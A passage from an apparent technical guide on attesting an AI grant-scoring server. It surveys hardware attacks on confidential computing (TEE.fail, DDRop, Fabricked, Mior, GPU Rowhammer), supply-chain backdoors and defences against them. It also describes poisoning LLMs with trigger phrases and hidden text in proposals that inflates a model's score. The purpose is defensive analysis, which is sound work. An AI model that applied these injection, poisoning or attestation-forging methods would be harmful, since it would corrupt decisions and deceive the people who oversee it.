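*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime on rented physical servers and found that it could detect a violation in under a second. Cutting the affected server's encrypted connections to the other servers took about three seconds in total. Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM was using Keylime continuously in its cloud, though to check firmware and operating systems rather than every file. Keylime can also run inside an AMD confidential VM, using a virtual TPM (*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential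 VMs using e-vTPMs*, 2023).

The PCRs keep a trace of everything measured since boot, so an intruder can't hide a program by running it and deleting it between two checks. The time between checks only affects how many scores the server produces before anyone notices the intrusion. The agency could have its case system hold each score until the next check passes.

Faster checks don't give Keylime new kinds of evidence. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists boot logs, IMA logs and PCRs as the system's only sources. *TPM-Attest* (2026) compares Keylime with a similar system for detecting cheating in online games and finds that neither inspects running memory. Both can repeat a check in under three seconds but would still miss the altered rubric at 9:41.

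False alarms are the other difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues summarise experiments on Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, in which healthy machines failed the check after unexpected operating system updates installed files whose hashes were not yet on the verifier's list. Ruffin and colleagues also found five ways for an attacker to evade IMA. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, and a rate from other machines would be a poor guide because it depends on how often they update. The agency should therefore run the check for a few weeks before letting it block scores.

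Sasaki and colleagues report that generating the list automatically reduces both problems. The new hashes should come from the software's publisher before the update, not from the updated server. The grant server will probably have fewer of these alarms than an ordinary server, because automatic updates can't write to its read-only disk.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) suggests granting access to sensitive assets as a lease, which the device can renew only while new evidence still shows it in the approved state. The agency would do better to lease the key to each new batch of applications than the key to the rubric, because refusing to renew the rubric's key won't remove an already decrypted rubric from the VM's memory. If the agency leases the batch keys, a server that fails its check can't decrypt new applications to score.

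### Following the program's path

*Control-flow attestation* tries to detect the exploit itself by recording the order in which a program's instructions run. One way is to extend a hash at every jump, much as a PCR accumulates measurements:

new value = H(old value || address of the next block of code)

Suppose the approved conversion software opens a file, checks its length, and extracts the text. If a malformed PDF makes the software jump from the length check into the attacker's code, the final value will differ from the normal path's.

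The verifier must be able to distinguish acceptable values from unacceptable ones, but a real program has an enormous number of legitimate paths. Ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 paths, before counting loops. If the verifier has the exact input, it can work out the right path, but then it could have run the program itself. Other designs use a separate hardware monitor to compare the program's behaviour with a model of what it is allowed to do.

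A more basic problem with language models is that the inference engine multiplies and adds in nearly the same order whatever the weights are, so changing a weight or a line of the rubric may not change the execution path. Control-flow attestation would therefore suit the PDF converter much better than the model.

### Adapters, prompts, documents and tools

Some changes to an AI system after start-up are deliberate. Staff load an adapter or edit a prompt, and a system that retrieves documents or uses tools takes in new text all day. Any of these changes can affect a score, but the agency can approve only some of them in advance.

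| What arrives | Can the server hash it on arrival? | Can the baseline cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Yes, before loading it | Yes |
| System prompt or rubric | Yes | Yes |
| Tool description, which explains to the model what a tool does and how to call it | Yes | Yes, but not the behaviour of a tool on another machine |
| Fixed collection of reference documents | Yes | Yes, as a dated snapshot |
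| Page retrieved live from the web | Yes | No |
| Reply from a tool | Yes | No |
| Applicant's proposal | Yes | No |

For the first four, measured code should compare each file's hash with the baseline before the model uses the file, and refuse any file that doesn't match. The arts adapter at 11:00 would then load only if the agency had already approved it. A list of approved hashes can't include a proposal that nobody has written yet, but hashing the last three still helps, because the decision record can then show exactly what the model read.

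Microsoft distinguishes attestation from *provenance*, the evidence of where a file came from and how it was built. Attestation establishes whether the running platform is acceptable, and provenance establishes whether to accept the file. The verifier needs both because an approved server can load a poisoned adapter, and a compromised server can run a sound one. Even good provenance doesn't make a document safe for a model to read, because a genuine, correctly signed report may contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

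Microsoft advises assuming that such attacks will happen and limiting what the model can do. The model proposes an action, and a *mediator*, an ordinary program with fixed rules, allows or blocks it. The mediator might allow only certain tools, restrict their arguments and limit how often the model can call them. Its code can go in the baseline, which makes it much easier to check than the model's behaviour.

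On the grant server, the mediator could accept only an assessment and a whole number from 0 to 100, and give the model no way to send email or open other applicants' files. Hidden text in a proposal could still raise a score to 95, because 95 is a permitted answer, and the human panel has to catch that.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

The weights can also change without any software writing to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Activating one row repeatedly and very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called *Rowhammer*. Researchers had used it against ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

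Researchers attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits they could flip across the four sections of memory they tested. Their program, which shared the GPU with a victim's image-recognition model, released a piece of memory containing a vulnerable bit, waited for the victim's software to put model weights there, and then flipped the bit.

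A single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Average accuracy across five models fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but about eight attempts were usually enough.

One bit can do so much damage because it can change a number's exponent. The 16-bit format these models used has five exponent bits, and the highest stands for 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value then dominates every sum it enters. Flips in the less important bits barely affected accuracy.

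The model file stays untouched throughout, so its hash still matches the baseline.

*Error-correcting memory* (ECC) stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair small errors. In 2025 it looked like an adequate defence, because turning it on stopped the attack. It also slowed machine-learning tests by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. It also showed that an attacker could use bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which control the memory each program can reach, and then read and write any of the GPU's memory. This is more dangerous than ruining a model, because the attacker can choose which weights to change and what to change them to.

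The number of flips has since risen enormously, according to Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, whose comparison also covers two other recent attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer:

| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
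| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The earlier attacks spent much of their time activating decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor activates the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys, and times those activations to avoid when the protection acts.

This is enough to defeat ECC. On these GPUs, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. With three, it may "correct" the data to another wrong value and report nothing. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. Some triple errors went undetected. Even after a detected error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, which gave the attacker's program time to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used these weaknesses to gain control of the system with ECC still on.

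The grant server's H100 is at lower risk. It uses a different kind of memory with its own error correction, and GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, which uses the same kind. This is weak evidence that the H100 is safe, because GPUHammer also found no flips on an RTX 3080, and GPUThor's stronger method was tried only on GDDR6 cards. Confidential mode helps more because it gives the whole GPU to one VM, which keeps another customer's attack program off it. The 8-billion-parameter model would fit on a cheaper A6000, but the agency would lose that protection and be using a card with a demonstrated weakness.

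The agency can also watch for damage. NVIDIA's tools show how many errors ECC has corrected, and a sudden rise deserves investigation. Scoring the same test proposal every hour would reveal damage as severe as ResNet50's, but probably not a slight change an attacker had made to favour one kind of proposal.

### Proof that a small device ran the model

Many AI systems run on devices far too small for a confidential VM, such as sensors that classify images or heart signals on the spot. Attestation can show that the right model is installed on such a device, but malware could still invent the result. *Proof of execution* covers the run itself:

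1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and names the function that the device should run.
2. A small trusted part of the device starts the function and protects it from interference.
3. If the function finishes, the trusted part signs a statement covering the challenge, the function, its input and its output.
4. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature and all these values are correct.

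The grant server's decision records serve a similar purpose, but they depend on everything inside the VM working correctly. Here, a much smaller piece of code attests to the run.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) does this on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of working memory. Arm's TrustZone-M divides the chip into a secure part and a normal part. Earlier designs put the model's software in the secure part, where a bug could expose the device's keys. VECODI runs that software in the normal part, and the secure part shields it from everything else there. This reduces the code in the secure part from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

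The test model, a version of ResNet, was 76 kilobytes, about 1/200,000 the size of the grant model. Protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. This doesn't include signing the proof, which took another 230 milliseconds and made the whole run about 20% longer. Kiri and colleagues exclude signing because any design would have to sign its result. That is fair when comparing designs, but someone deciding whether to use proofs at all should count it.

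The device also ignores interrupts while the function runs, so nothing can tamper with the function partway through. This means the device can't respond to anything else for more than a second, which is acceptable for a camera that counts birds but may be too long for a device that also has to stop a machine.

The proof covers reading the sensor as well as running the model, so malware can't substitute a stored image, but someone could still hold a photograph in front of the camera. If the inference code has an exploitable bug, the result may be wrong, though the bug shouldn't compromise the secure part. VECODI also doesn't cover physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip to cause errors, which is a weakness for equipment that people can pick up and take away.

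Microsoft's advice for AI on customers' own premises also covers devices that may be offline for long periods. While offline, they can't receive revocations or new policies, so they have to check software locally and postpone risky operations until they can get acceptable evidence. Changes made on site should show up as departures from the baseline instead of quietly becoming the new one. Leases also have to be longer. A device that connects once a week needs a lease of at least a week, and if it is compromised, it could keep using whatever the lease covers until the lease expires.

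## Judging the risk from attackers who control the hardware

Every check described so far assumes that a processor signs only true statements about the software it runs. Researchers have broken that assumption on Intel and AMD servers, in one case with $159 of parts and in others with no special equipment. The hosting company in the grant example could attempt any of these attacks, because it controls the server's software and owns the building.

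A verifier mainly needs to know whether each attack can make a false report pass. An attack that *leaks* lets someone read the rubric or a key from the VM, but the attestation report stays true. An attack that *forges* produces a passing report for a machine running something else. A leaked rubric lets some applicants tailor their applications to the model until the agency replaces it. A host that can forge reports can invent scores, and the key broker and the case system will accept its machine as genuine.

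A leak can also lead to forgery, because the leaked secret may be a signing key. A host that reads the scoring program's private key from memory can sign invented decision records while the attestation report stays genuine. The counter in each record gives some protection, since a forged record may leave the log with two different records under the same number.

### TEE.fail and a stolen signing key

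*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that they disclosed in October 2025. They used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module, to record encrypted data travelling to and from memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

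The attack breaks the assumption that someone who sees only encrypted memory learns nothing useful. Intel's encryption produces repeating ciphertexts, which let Chuang and colleagues recover a key from a program that Intel supplies to certify each machine's attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on that program. Anyone with the key can sign a report containing any measurements, even on a computer with no TEE.

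*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It adds that the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and that the forgery still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. That status was accurate for the machine whose key signed the report, because its owner had installed every update.

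The grant agency's verifier would reject nonsensical measurements, but a forger could just as easily fill in the approved ones, along with the agency's nonce and the public key of a false server. All seven basic checks would then pass. The agency could detect the forgery from the chip's identity only if the stolen key came from a machine that isn't on the agency's list.

Checking the GPU's report as well doesn't stop an attacker who can forge the Intel report. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged Intel report with genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer, which let them pass both checks while running a language-model interface with no TEE protection. They did this with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX.

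Their AMD result is narrower because the attack leaks keys but doesn't forge an AMD report. On a Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential VM. AMD's *ciphertext hiding* feature, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted VM memory, didn't protect against an attacker watching the memory connection. The library also followed AMD's and Intel's advice to keep its timing and memory accesses independent of secrets, but the keys still leaked.

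### DDRop and a false launch measurement

The write-dropping device built by De Meulemeester and colleagues costs $159 in parts when made in batches of ten, not counting development or assembly. Someone has to make one brief visit to the server to install it. After that, an attacker who controls the server's software can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness protection in TDX, SGX on servers and SEV-SNP. The TDX module does not check that its writes reach memory, so if the device discards selected writes, old data chosen by the attacker stays in place. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to give their own VM access to the records the module keeps about that VM. They replaced the VM's launch measurement with that of a trusted VM, and the module then issued a valid report containing the false value.

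A verifier would see a genuine Intel machine with current firmware, debug mode off and the approved measurement. The runtime registers wouldn't expose the fraud, because the guest's software fills them in, and a rogue VM can send the approved hashes in the approved order. If the hosting company did this on the server the agency rents, the chip's identity would match too.

TDX's cryptographic integrity mode wouldn't keep the rubric secret, because it wouldn't stop the researchers from forging the measurement of their own VM. The key broker would then send the rubric's key to that rogue VM. The mode would stop another of their attacks, in which they switched someone else's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and put the original data back.

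According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. The device can also interfere with AMD's confidential VMs, but the researchers report forged attestation only on TDX.

Attacks that give the processor a false picture of its memory go back to BadRAM (2024), which made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that an attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address. AMD and Intel responded by checking for such duplicates at start-up. In 2025, researchers got round that check with Battering RAM, a device costing under $50 that creates the duplicates while the server is running. It works only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that the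 device could falsify AMD's attestation.

DDR5's new command format blocks Battering RAM, but DDRop exploits the same missing protection in another way. Battering RAM's inventors told The Hacker News (2025) that a real defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

### Attacks on AMD servers through software alone

Three attacks published in 2026 let the host forge AMD reports without opening the case. All of them interfere with how the security co-processor sets up memory protection. The setup relies on the co-processor's writes reaching the intended memory. But those writes travel over a network inside the chip, and the motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, sets some of the routes.

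- In **Fabricked**, Schlüter and colleagues sent some of the co-processor's writes to the wrong place. The Reverse Map Table stayed incomplete and no longer kept the hypervisor out.
- In **BreakFAST**, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the co-processor into changing protected settings on the hypervisor's behalf. They confirmed it on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and succeeded every time.
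- **Mior** also leaves part of the Reverse Map Table unset. *Mior* (2026) explains that the co-processor's reads and writes go to a device under the attacker's control instead of to memory, so its start-up checks still pass.

In each case, the researchers could switch on debug mode in a protected VM and forge attestation. For Mior, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on.

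The verifier would again see a valid signature and the approved measurement, but these attackers alter the measurement and let the co-processor sign it, so they don't need to steal AMD's signing key. AMD's certificate for that key still records the firmware versions, so once AMD fixes a flaw, a verifier can reject every machine that lacks the fix. The verifier can't do this against TEE.fail and DDRop, because they work on fully updated machines.

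The agency should expect more attacks of this kind. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), targeted the set-up of the same table on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another report, in which a malicious hypervisor makes the co-processor read out-of-date memory and lose a guest's recent changes.

Intel's smaller number of known flaws does not show that its start-up is safer. AMD publishes much more for researchers to work with, which may explain some of the difference. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both companies but soon gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented.

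### Skyfall, a leak without a forgery

*SKYFALL* describes an attack in which privileged software recovers data left in a processor's cache. The Hacker News reports that the hypervisor makes a confidential VM fail to start, then reads saved state that the processor hasn't cleaned up. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM.

The researchers made their test easier by changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. On the grant server, that change would alter the kernel's measurement. They say a real attacker could instead run the unmodified VM one step at a time until the key appeared.

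Skyfall doesn't falsify the launch measurement, so a report from the grant server would still be true, but it would be less useful because an attacker who obtained the disk key could unlock the rubric. If the agency learns that someone used the attack, it should treat every secret the VM has held as exposed.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Access needed | Platforms | Equipment cost | Can reports be forged? | Fix as of December 2026 |
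|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Control of the software; physical access to the memory | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel; on AMD it leaked keys from a VM | AMD plans none; Intel can't fix its encryption with an update |
| DDRop | Control of the software; one short visit | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Yes, on TDX | Full protection needs redesigned memory encryption |
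| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Yes | Yes |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Yes | Yes |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on Zen 5 | A device such as a graphics card | Yes | SEV firmware dated August; platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | None | No | Microcode dated August; platform firmware due in November |

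The price of the parts understates the difficulty of these attacks, since researchers spent months developing the methods. But De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and firmware, so the next person won't have to start from nothing. A research grant can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the price of the parts wouldn't deter anyone tempted to falsify one, though a locked rack, a camera and the prospect of losing their job might well.

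### Minimum versions for AMD servers

A verifier needs the exact version numbers that contain each fix. For Fabricked they come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), and for BreakFAST from a bulletin that AMD (2026) first published in May. AMD prints them in hexadecimal, so its 0x1D appears here as 29:

| Processor series | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
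| EPYC 7003 | SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 set | The same |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | SNP firmware 28 | Boot loader 12 |
| EPYC 9005 | SNP firmware 5 | Co-processor operating system 2 |

The certificate lists these components separately, and the verifier has to check each one. An EPYC 9005 server with SNP firmware 5 meets the minimum for Fabricked but fails the minimum for BreakFAST if its co-processor's operating system is still at version 1. On an EPYC 7003, the verifier also has to check the mitigation bit.

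AMD sent these fixes to server makers in November and December 2025, at least four months before the researchers published. A year later, a hosting company has little excuse for not installing them. If the grant server still lacks them, the agency should withhold the rubric's key until the company installs them.

Mior needs a separate check because it exploits a different flaw from Fabricked and works even if the Fabricked fix is installed. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. Server makers must then include the platform firmware in their BIOS updates, and the hosting company must install those updates. In early December the agency should assume that an AMD server is still exposed to Mior unless the hosting company can show otherwise, and it should raise its minimum versions as soon as the complete fix is available.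 The same applies to Skyfall, for which the platform firmware fix was due in November.

Version checks also depend on a secret built into each chip, from which its signing key is derived. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts this secret on EPYC Milan (the 7003 series). An attacker with the secret could presumably derive the key for firmware the machine isn't running and pass the version check. Updating wouldn't help if the attacker had already copied the secret, since the chip can't replace it. An agency choosing a new server has good reason to avoid that series.

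New attacks also cast doubt on old reports. Suppose the grant server passed every check in March 2026. The agency now knows that a host could have used Mior to forge that result, but it cannot tell from the saved report whether the host did. If an applicant appeals, the agency can run the model again on a server with a different host. A large difference between the two outputs would justify a closer look, though small differences can occur without tampering.

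### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel don't deny that the physical attacks work. In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because such attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement leaves unchanged its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

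AMD and Intel have a reasonable case, because they published these limits before the attacks appeared and designed the technology for data centres, where the operator guards the machines. They also gave up freshness to protect much more memory. A customer who trusts a cloud company's buildings but worries about a hacked hypervisor still gets most of the promised protection, as long as everyone installs the updates.

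De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "*even from the cloud provider*". The provider's technicians and contractors can reach the racks. Someone could fit an interposer to a server in transit, and a government could compel the provider to give it access. Chuang and colleagues add that many services use TEEs precisely so that customers won't have to trust the operator, and they advise that TEE users "must ensure they trust their cloud."

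The researchers have the better argument where the operator is the suspect, as it may be in the grant example. The makers assume that the person who controls the hypervisor is not the person who can touch the memory, but at a hosting company these may be colleagues or the same person. It was also easier to dismiss watching the memory connection as a specialist attack when the equipment cost $170,000.

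Companies also sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security co-processor. AMD places the attack outside the threat model but fixed it anyway, and lists a platform information bit associated with the fix. The agency should add that bit to its checks. TEE.fail is different, because Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption.

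### Who should have the machine

If updates can't stop someone with access to the memory, the agency has to consider who has that access. Buying a server and keeping it in the agency's own building removes the hosting company's access, but it lets the agency's staff open the machine, and an applicant may suspect the agency itself.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), which is a different paper from Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits*, recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side. It suggests large cloud companies, which tightly control access to their data centres and often don't disclose where they are. Such a company probably doesn't care who wins a research grant, while a small local firm might care if its director sits on the board of an applicant's university.

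Neutrality means that the attacker has to corrupt someone inside an organisation that gains nothing from the fraud and could lose customers over it. It doesn't rule out a bribed technician or a court order.

### Accepting only known machines

A standard attestation report shows that a processor is genuine but not which building it is in. An attacker using TEE.fail can therefore buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and use the key to imitate any other machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a trusted data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) takes a similar approach for confidential VMs.

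Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain services began introducing both measures after TEE.fail. The grant agency already does this when it checks chip identities against its list to detect a redirected connection. An attacker therefore can't use a key stolen from an unlisted server and has to reach one of the listed machines.

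The list is reliable only if its records are accurate, so someone has to confirm where each machine is. The agency should remove a machine from the list when it leaves the data centre for repair, and should be slow to add it back. If someone copied the machine's key during the few days it was away, its reports will still pass after it returns.

A list does nothing against the company that houses the listed machines. This is why it works best together with a neutral host.

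### What an inspection can find

An independent inspector could open the grant server before each funding round and look for unfamiliar boards between the processor and the memory. The equipment that Chuang and colleagues used was fairly conspicuous, and it forced the memory to run more slowly. DDRop's board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, so the agency can't rely on slow memory as a warning.

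Timing is a bigger problem, because an attacker who has copied a signing key can remove the equipment and keep forging reports, and a later inspection will find an ordinary server. DDRop only has to be in place when the attacker falsifies the measurement. Inspection therefore works better if it is done at the start and followed by numbered seals on the case and a log of everyone who opens the rack. If the inspector finds a broken seal, the agency should stop using that processor's reports, even if nothing is attached to the memory.

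Someone independent has to check the seals, which is difficult in a large cloud data centre. The company won't let every customer send an inspector, so the agency may have to accept an outside auditor's findings on the whole site. It can still ask whether the audit covered access to the memory of running servers or only entry to the building.

### Restoring freshness in new hardware

Processors with stronger memory protection would reduce the need for guards. Freshness protection would stop DDRop. TEE.fail calls for encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same data. Early SGX provided both, but Chuang and colleagues say that extending them to large memories needs more research.

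The agency can't add this protection to a server it already rents, but it can ask about it when the contract comes up for renewal. It should ask specifically about freshness, because "memory integrity" can mean much weaker protection, as it does in TDX.

New memory encryption also wouldn't have stopped Fabricked, BreakFAST or Mior. In those attacks the encryption works as designed, but the attacker can change the settings around it.

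### Reports from two makers

Most known flaws affect only one maker's reports each. For example, Mior forges AMD's reports and DDRop forges Intel's. The agency could therefore score each application on both an AMD server and an Intel server, and accept the score only if the two signed records agree. An attacker would then need a working attack on both.

How much this helps depends on who runs the servers. Suppose each server has a 2% chance of being compromised. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if one hosting company runs both servers and is willing to cheat, it can attack both, and the chance stays close to 2%. Using two hardware makers at one hosting company therefore reduces the risk much less than using two independent operators.

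TEE.fail got past both the Intel and NVIDIA checks with one stolen Intel key, so an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in the same server don't count as two independent makers.

The second server also needs the model and the rubric, so a thief could steal them from either machine. Rounding may also make the servers' scores differ even when nobody has tampered with either one, so the agency should use the same type of GPU and the same batch sizes on both, and have a person review the applications on which they still disagree.

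The agency could rescore a random sample of applications on the second server instead of all of them. This would probably miss a single altered score, so the agency should also rescore every application under appeal. If the agency can afford only one change, moving the existing server to a neutral host would probably reduce the risk more than adding another server at the same company.

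## Judging the risk from tampering before delivery

Suppose someone plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) in one of the scoring program's libraries in January, and the agency approves its baseline in March. The agency hashes the library along with everything else, so the hash of the backdoored version becomes the reference value. From then on, every measurement matches, every attestation report passes, and every decision record traces back to approved software. Later replacing the library with a clean copy would make the check fail.

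Attestation can't reveal tampering that happened before delivery, so the agency has to find it before approval or rely on someone else to do so. The agency's chances of finding it depend on where the attacker got in.

### SolarWinds: a malicious product with a genuine signature

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, by a security company that helped with the investigation, explains how intruders changed Orion between the source code and the finished product. They put a program called Sunspot on a server that built Orion, and it worked like this:

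1. Sunspot looked every second for a running build tool and checked whether the tool was building Orion.
2. It checked the hash of one source file, to be sure that its own version would fit and the build wouldn't fail.
3. It swapped in its version, which contained the backdoor, before the compiler read the file.
4. When the build finished, it put the original file back.

A developer who opened the source file afterwards would have found nothing wrong with it.

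According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds sent out an update containing the intruders' test code in October 2019. By February 2020 the intruders were inserting the real backdoor, and SolarWinds signed the backdoored updates and distributed them as ordinary ones. They went to as many as 18,000 customers (Vumetric's *Sunspot malware used to insert backdoor into SolarWinds product* (2021)), though SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred received further malware. The attack became public in December 2020, about ten months after the intruders began inserting the backdoor.

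The signature on the malicious Orion release was genuine, so checking it didn't reveal the swap. A reproducible build would have exposed it if SolarWinds had also built Orion on a clean machine and compared the two hashes. Customers couldn't have made that comparison without the source code. The comparison would have failed if the intruders had infected both machines or changed the file in SolarWinds's source repository. A transparency log would have recorded the malicious release like any other, but customers could have used the log later to help work out whether they had run that release.

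### xz: an archive that differed from its source

xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan spent about three years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on a machine through ssh, the usual program for logging in remotely.

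Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the XZ backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower. The backdoored versions had already reached Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but their maintainers removed them before many people had installed them (Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*).

Jia Tan had split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Freund wrote on the Openwall (2024) mailing list that the instructions that unpacked it and built it into the library were "solely in the distributed tarballs". Tarballs are the archives that developers publish with each release, and many distributions build from them instead of from the repository. Anyone reviewing the repository would have missed the part that activated the backdoor.

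Rebuilding xz from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored library, so xz would have passed an ordinary reproducibility check. Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the release archive and once from the snapshot that GitHub makes of the repository. The two libraries should be identical, and a difference would be a reason to investigate. Comparing the two sets of source files directly works less well, because honest maintainers often add generated files to their archives.

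Malka's method might still have missed the backdoor if both builds had been made on a system the hidden script didn't target. The script checked where it was running and installed the backdoor only on certain distributions with certain features. Anyone making the comparison should therefore use the same environment they use to build the software they ship.

Jia Tan could have made both builds match by also putting the missing instructions in the repository, where more people might have read them.

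| Where the attacker makes the change | Would rebuilding expose it? |
|---|---|
| On the build server, as at SolarWinds | Yes, if someone builds the same source on a clean machine |
| In the release archive only, as with xz | Only if someone also builds from the public repository, in an environment the attacker targeted |
| In the public source | No; somebody has to read the code |
| In a compiler that every builder uses | No, unless someone rebuilds the compiler from something simpler |

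It may be possible to reduce the risk in the last row. Malka describes projects that build a modern compiler in stages, starting from a program small enough to check by hand (357 bytes in one project).

The grant agency's easiest defence is probably to use less software. Each library it removes from the scoring container leaves one fewer group of outside developers to trust. It can also wait a few weeks before adopting new releases, unless they fix a security flaw. Waiting would have avoided the xz backdoor, which Freund found about five weeks after the first bad release, but not the one in Orion.

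### Poisoned weights with a matching hash

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor in the weights without touching the model's code. The publisher then signs the backdoored weights, and dm-verity confirms every block because the weights match what was published. The backdoor is also much harder to find than one in source code, because nobody can read 8 billion numbers as they would read code.

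Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much data a poisoning attack needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack didn't work reliably with 100.

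For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a meaningful share of the training data, though many people had assumed otherwise.

The grant model has 8 billion parameters, which is within the range tested in the experiment. But the models in the experiment were taught to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and no use to an applicant. A dishonest applicant would want a phrase that adds 20 points to a score without being noticed, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. Many current models also train on much more text for their size than the models in the experiment did.

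Training-data *provenance*, a signed record of where each document came from, can show that nobody changed the collection after the publisher assembled it. If someone later finds that a website was planting poisoned pages, the record also shows which models were trained on them. It doesn't show that a page was free of poison when it was collected, and anyone can put 250 pages on the web. At 1,000 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens would be 260 million documents, too many for people to read. Publishers of open models also often don't release their training data.

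Provenance is much more useful for the agency's own fine-tuning, which might use a few thousand past proposals and their scores, all from the agency's files. Staff can record who added each example, compare the scores with the original decisions and read a good share of the proposals.

An audit on secret test proposals, like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed, would probably miss a backdoor because none of the proposals would contain the trigger. The agency could instead have another model reword a sample of real proposals, then score both versions. Rewording tends to remove an exact phrase, so a large drop in the score would be a reason to investigate. The agency could also compare the model's scores with those from an unrelated publisher's model. Neither test would prove that the weights have no backdoor, and a trigger based on a topic or writing style could survive rewording.

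### PKfail and AMD's microcode signatures

Below the operating system, the agency depends on keys that other companies chose. The *platform key* is the top key in secure boot, and whoever has its private half can authorise changes to the lists of accepted signers.

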